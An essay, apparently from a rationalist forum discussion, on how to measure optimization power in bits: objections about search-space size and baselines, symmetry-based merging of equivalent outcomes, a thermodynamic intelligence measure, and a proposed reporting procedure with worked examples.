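In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tim Tyler objects that enlarging the search space need not make a problem harder. Someone looking for a short program that reproduces the human genome can search all programs under 1 gigabyte or all programs under 10, and the problem is probably equally hard either way. But if all programs are equally likely and only one is good enough, finding it scores about 8 billion bits in the smaller space and 80 billion in the larger one.

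Merging answers this objection when the additional states are copies. Suppose the computer ignores any bits after the end of the program. Then a fraction 2^−L of the strings of any greater length run a given L-bit program. If all strings that run the same program count as one result, finding it scores L bits in either space. Another comment in the thread suggests a similar remedy, using a Solomonoff prior as the baseline, which makes shorter programs more likely.

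But merging doesn't help when the additional states are worse than the original ones. Stuart Armstrong, who took up Tyler's objection in 2012, gave the example of an agent that prints a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. It prints 0, which scores 33.2 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66.4 bits if it allows twenty. The agent ranks every number differently, so no group that respects the ranking can merge them.

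*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* avoids this by measuring the change from a starting point. It defines the "work" of an optimization process as the difference in entropy between the set of outcomes at least as good as the start and the set at least as good as the result. If the printer would otherwise have printed 999, there are 1,000 numbers at least as good as 999 and one at least as good as 0. The work is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits for both printers because the size of the space cancels, but anyone using this measure has to justify the starting point instead.

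Sometimes the baseline is wrong. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either hold or break in one of very many ways. If there are 1,023 ways to break them, each as likely as the laws holding, an ordinary day scores 10 bits. Merging the violations into one outcome doesn't change this, because that outcome keeps their combined probability. Treating the two classes as equally likely reduces the score to 1 bit, which is still too high. The commenter proposes using what would have happened anyway as the baseline, which gives 0 bits.

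Tyler also argues that difficulty depends on what surrounds a target as well as on its size. The three counts don't capture this because they measure only the target's size. In reply to a similar comment, Yudkowsky said that effort is a separate quantity, since a problem that is hard for one kind of search can be easy for another.

### Armstrong's objection to the baseline

Armstrong also pointed out that the baseline already depends on treating different states as the same. A complete description of the final state includes the optimizer, in this case the machines, so that state could never occur without them. To say that the counters would have landed this way one time in 64 without the machines, we have to match each state that contains the machines with one that doesn't. Armstrong asked what makes two such worlds the same "apart from" the optimizer, especially if the optimizer would never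 have allowed one of them to happen.

For the machines, the solution is to describe only the positions of the counters. This coarser description merges states, but symmetry cannot justify the merging, because removing the machines changes what happens next and so fails the dynamics condition. Someone therefore has to decide what to leave out of the description before looking for a symmetry group. That decision is fairly easy for two counters on a table, but much harder for an optimizer that has changed most of its surroundings.

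*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* suggests that its notion of work resolves Armstrong's objections. It does seem to answer the objection about the size of the space. It also makes the remaining choices explicit, because nobody can calculate a score without first specifying the configurations, the events, their probabilities and the objectives. But someone still has to choose the probabilities, and the essay does not explain how to remove a powerful optimizer's influence from them.

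### Is the default distribution arbitrary?

Other critics think the choice of baseline is the whole problem. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says a measure of optimization should reflect that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. But only the default distribution captures this difference, so whoever constructs it must already know which tasks are easy. Critics in the thread also object that probabilities depend on what someone knows, while optimization should be a fact about the world.

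A reply uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot is 1/2,048, the robot scores 11 bits. Knowing more about the robot does not reduce this score, because the probability is for a room without the robot. Anyone who doubts a hypothetical probability can estimate it by setting up the same mess with and without the robot. This answers the objection in principle, but to be 95% confident that the probability is below 1/2,048, one would have to leave about 6,100 messy rooms alone and find that none became tidy.

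Merging doesn't make the baseline less arbitrary, because a merged score still depends on the baseline probabilities. But symmetry can let people who disagree about the baseline agree on part of the score. Suppose the room has two tidy arrangements that are mirror images, and the robot's instructions call for one of them. One critic thinks the room would become tidy by itself one time in 2,048, so she gives the robot 11 bits for reaching a tidy arrangement. Another thinks it would happen one time in 64, so he gives it 6 bits. If both accept that nothing but the robot favors either arrangement, they both add exactly 1 bit for reaching the one it was instructed to reach.

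### The 2023 impossibility result

*Optimisation Measures* lists conditions that a good measure should meet. Only expected utility, with a chosen scale and zero point, can meet the six formal ones. The proof starts from the averaging condition, which gives each outcome its own score. The average score must rise whenever expected utility rises, so it ranks every gamble over outcomes in the same order as expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result about choices under uncertainty, then implies that the scores are the utilities with a different scale and zero point. A seventh, informal condition requires the measure to be interesting and not weird. This excludes simply restating expected utility, which seems to be all that the other six allow.

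Besides jumping at near-ties, Yudkowsky's measure can be above zero when expected utility has not changed, and it can give a lower score to the action with the higher expected utility. The second failure occurs, for example, when three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best and worst outcomes equally often has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average.

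None of the conditions concerns symmetry between outcomes. Two of them make the score independent of the scale and zero point of utility, but they don't require the score to stay the same when someone splits an outcome into labeled copies. If a measure meets the six formal conditions, so does that measure multiplied by the number of outcomes listed. Splitting every outcome into two meaninglessly labeled copies would then double the score, so a requirement that such labels not affect the score would have to be added separately.

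If a measure meets all six formal conditions, each outcome's score is its utility on another scale, so symmetric copies with the same utility always get the same score. The measure therefore cannot give a machine extra credit for always choosing the same copy.

### Choosing the group after the result

The score also depends on the group, and someone who chooses the group after seeing the result can make the score as low as they like. Suppose the eight cells form a ring, machine 1 puts its counter in cell 1, and machine 2 puts its counter in cell 2.

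| Changes that supposedly make no difference | Copies, including the original | Merged score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 6 |
| exchanging the machines | 2 | 5 |
| moving both counters equally far around the ring | 8 | 3 |
| both of these | 16 | 2 |
| moving each counter any distance separately | 64 | 0 |

Rearranging equally likely states leaves them equally likely, so all of these groups preserve the baseline. The baseline condition alone therefore does not rule out any of them.

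The ranking condition protects the score if someone fixes the ranking first. Permitted groups then exchange only tied states, which Yudkowsky's target already includes. For the blood samples, only the first row of the table is acceptable. In a game whose only rule is that the counters must end up next to each other, the fourth row is right, because 16 of the 64 placements succeed. People who disagree about the group therefore disagree about which outcomes are equally good, and they need to settle that before they see the result.

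### A thermodynamic measure of intelligence

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as making rare but valid outcomes more likely. What makes an outcome valid depends on the domain. For example, a sentence might have to be coherent and a program might have to run. If a set V of rare, valid outcomes has probability δ under the passive baseline and probability P when the system acts, the system's intelligence is

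I = (P − δ)/δ

Adding 1 to I and taking the logarithm gives log₂ (1 + I) = log₂ (P/δ). If the system always reaches V, this equals optimization power, log₂ (1/δ). If it succeeds half the time, it scores 1 bit less. The measure uses real probabilities throughout, so it meets the chance requirement for systems that always succeed.

The measure I meets the addition requirement only on the logarithmic scale, as log₂(1 + I). One machine that always chooses the right cell out of eight has I = 7, or 3 bits, and two such machines together have I = 63, or 6 bits. As Chattopadhyay notes for repeated control, the factors 1 + I multiply, so their logarithms add. The paper's main table takes the logarithm twice, and scores on that scale do not add.

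The labels requirement is more of a problem because the definition constructs V by taking the least likely valid outcomes until their total baseline probability reaches δ. Suppose every placement of the two counters is valid, δ is 1/8, and the description ignores which machine placed which counter. Each arrangement with both counters in the same cell has probability 1/64, and each of the others has probability 1/32. V therefore consists of the eight arrangements with both counters in the same cell. A system that always produces one of these arrangements has I = 7, or 3 bits.

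Now suppose someone stamps the tray with one of four colors at random whenever the counters are in different cells. Each stamped arrangement has probability 1/128, so stamped arrangements are now the rarest and V contains only these. The same system never reaches V, so its intelligence falls from 7 to −1, the lowest possible value, even though nobody uses the color. Merging the colors before constructing V restores the original score.

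A coarser description can also raise the score when a system misses its target. Suppose V is the single placement with machine 1's counter in cell 1 and machine 2's in cell 2, and the system always swaps the two. Its intelligence is −1. If either order counts, the system always succeeds and its intelligence is 31, or 5 bits. The paper's first lemma gives a safer quantity, because relative entropy cannot rise when a description becomes coarser. For this system, the relative entropy is 6 bits with the order included and 5 without it.

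The paper's estimates for language show that merging can matter less for comparisons than for individual scores. The paper assumes that there are 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences, of which about 10⁷ are exemplary. An expert writer who always produces exemplary sentences scores 48.8 bits. GPT-5 scores 45.8 bits because its prose is slightly more predictable, from which the paper infers that it produces exemplary sentences an eighth as often. If every exemplary sentence had four equally good wordings and the estimate counted only one of them, both scores would be 2 bits too high, but the gap would still be 3 bits. The gap depends on the inference from predictability, which is weak evidence of quality.

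Chattopadhyay says that a score is meaningful only with a stated baseline, validity criterion, level of description and resolution. The colored stamps example shows that we also need to state which outcomes count as copies.

### A reporting procedure

The following procedure records these choices and separates the bits that people are likely to disagree about. The first four steps come before anyone sees the result.

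1. Describe the states and rank them, including any tolerance for near-ties.
2. Name the symmetry group, and say why its transformations make no difference to the ranking.
3. Give the baseline and where it comes from, such as an experiment without the optimizer or an assumption of equal probabilities.
4. Name the denominator, meaning the set of states that the target is compared with. It might be the whole state space, the states that the system can reach, or a single basin of attraction.
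5. Report the bits for reaching the class, which is −log₂ of the baseline probability of the target and all its copies.
6. On a separate line, report the bits for selecting a member, which is log₂ of the class's baseline probability divided by that of the chosen member.

Three of the earlier examples would look like this:

| | Blood samples in slots 1 and 2 | Both counters in cell 1 | Tile that usually arrives upright |
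|---|---|---|---|
| Group | exchanging the machines | exchanging the machines | quarter turns |
| Baseline | random, independent cells | random, independent cells | 1/100 for the upright fit, 1/400 for each other fit |
| Denominator | 64 placements | 64 placements | 360 orientations |
| Reaching the class | 5 bits | 6 bits | 5.84 bits |
| Selecting a member | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |

For the blood samples, exchanging the machines defines the class but is not harmless, so the report should describe the selection bit as part of the goal. Readers who care about identity can add the two lines to get the separate count, and others can use just the line for reaching the class, which is the merged count.

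The selection line requires either a target named in advance or repeated runs. With repeated runs and k equally likely copies, the entry is log₂ k − H(p), the average selection term from the discussion of unequal attractors. After a single run with no named target, the report should leave the line blank. If the system stays in the basin where it starts, the report should credit the selection bits to whoever chose the starting point.

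A class count can go on a third line, along with the number of classes. It should not be added to the other two, because it usually assumes a different baseline.
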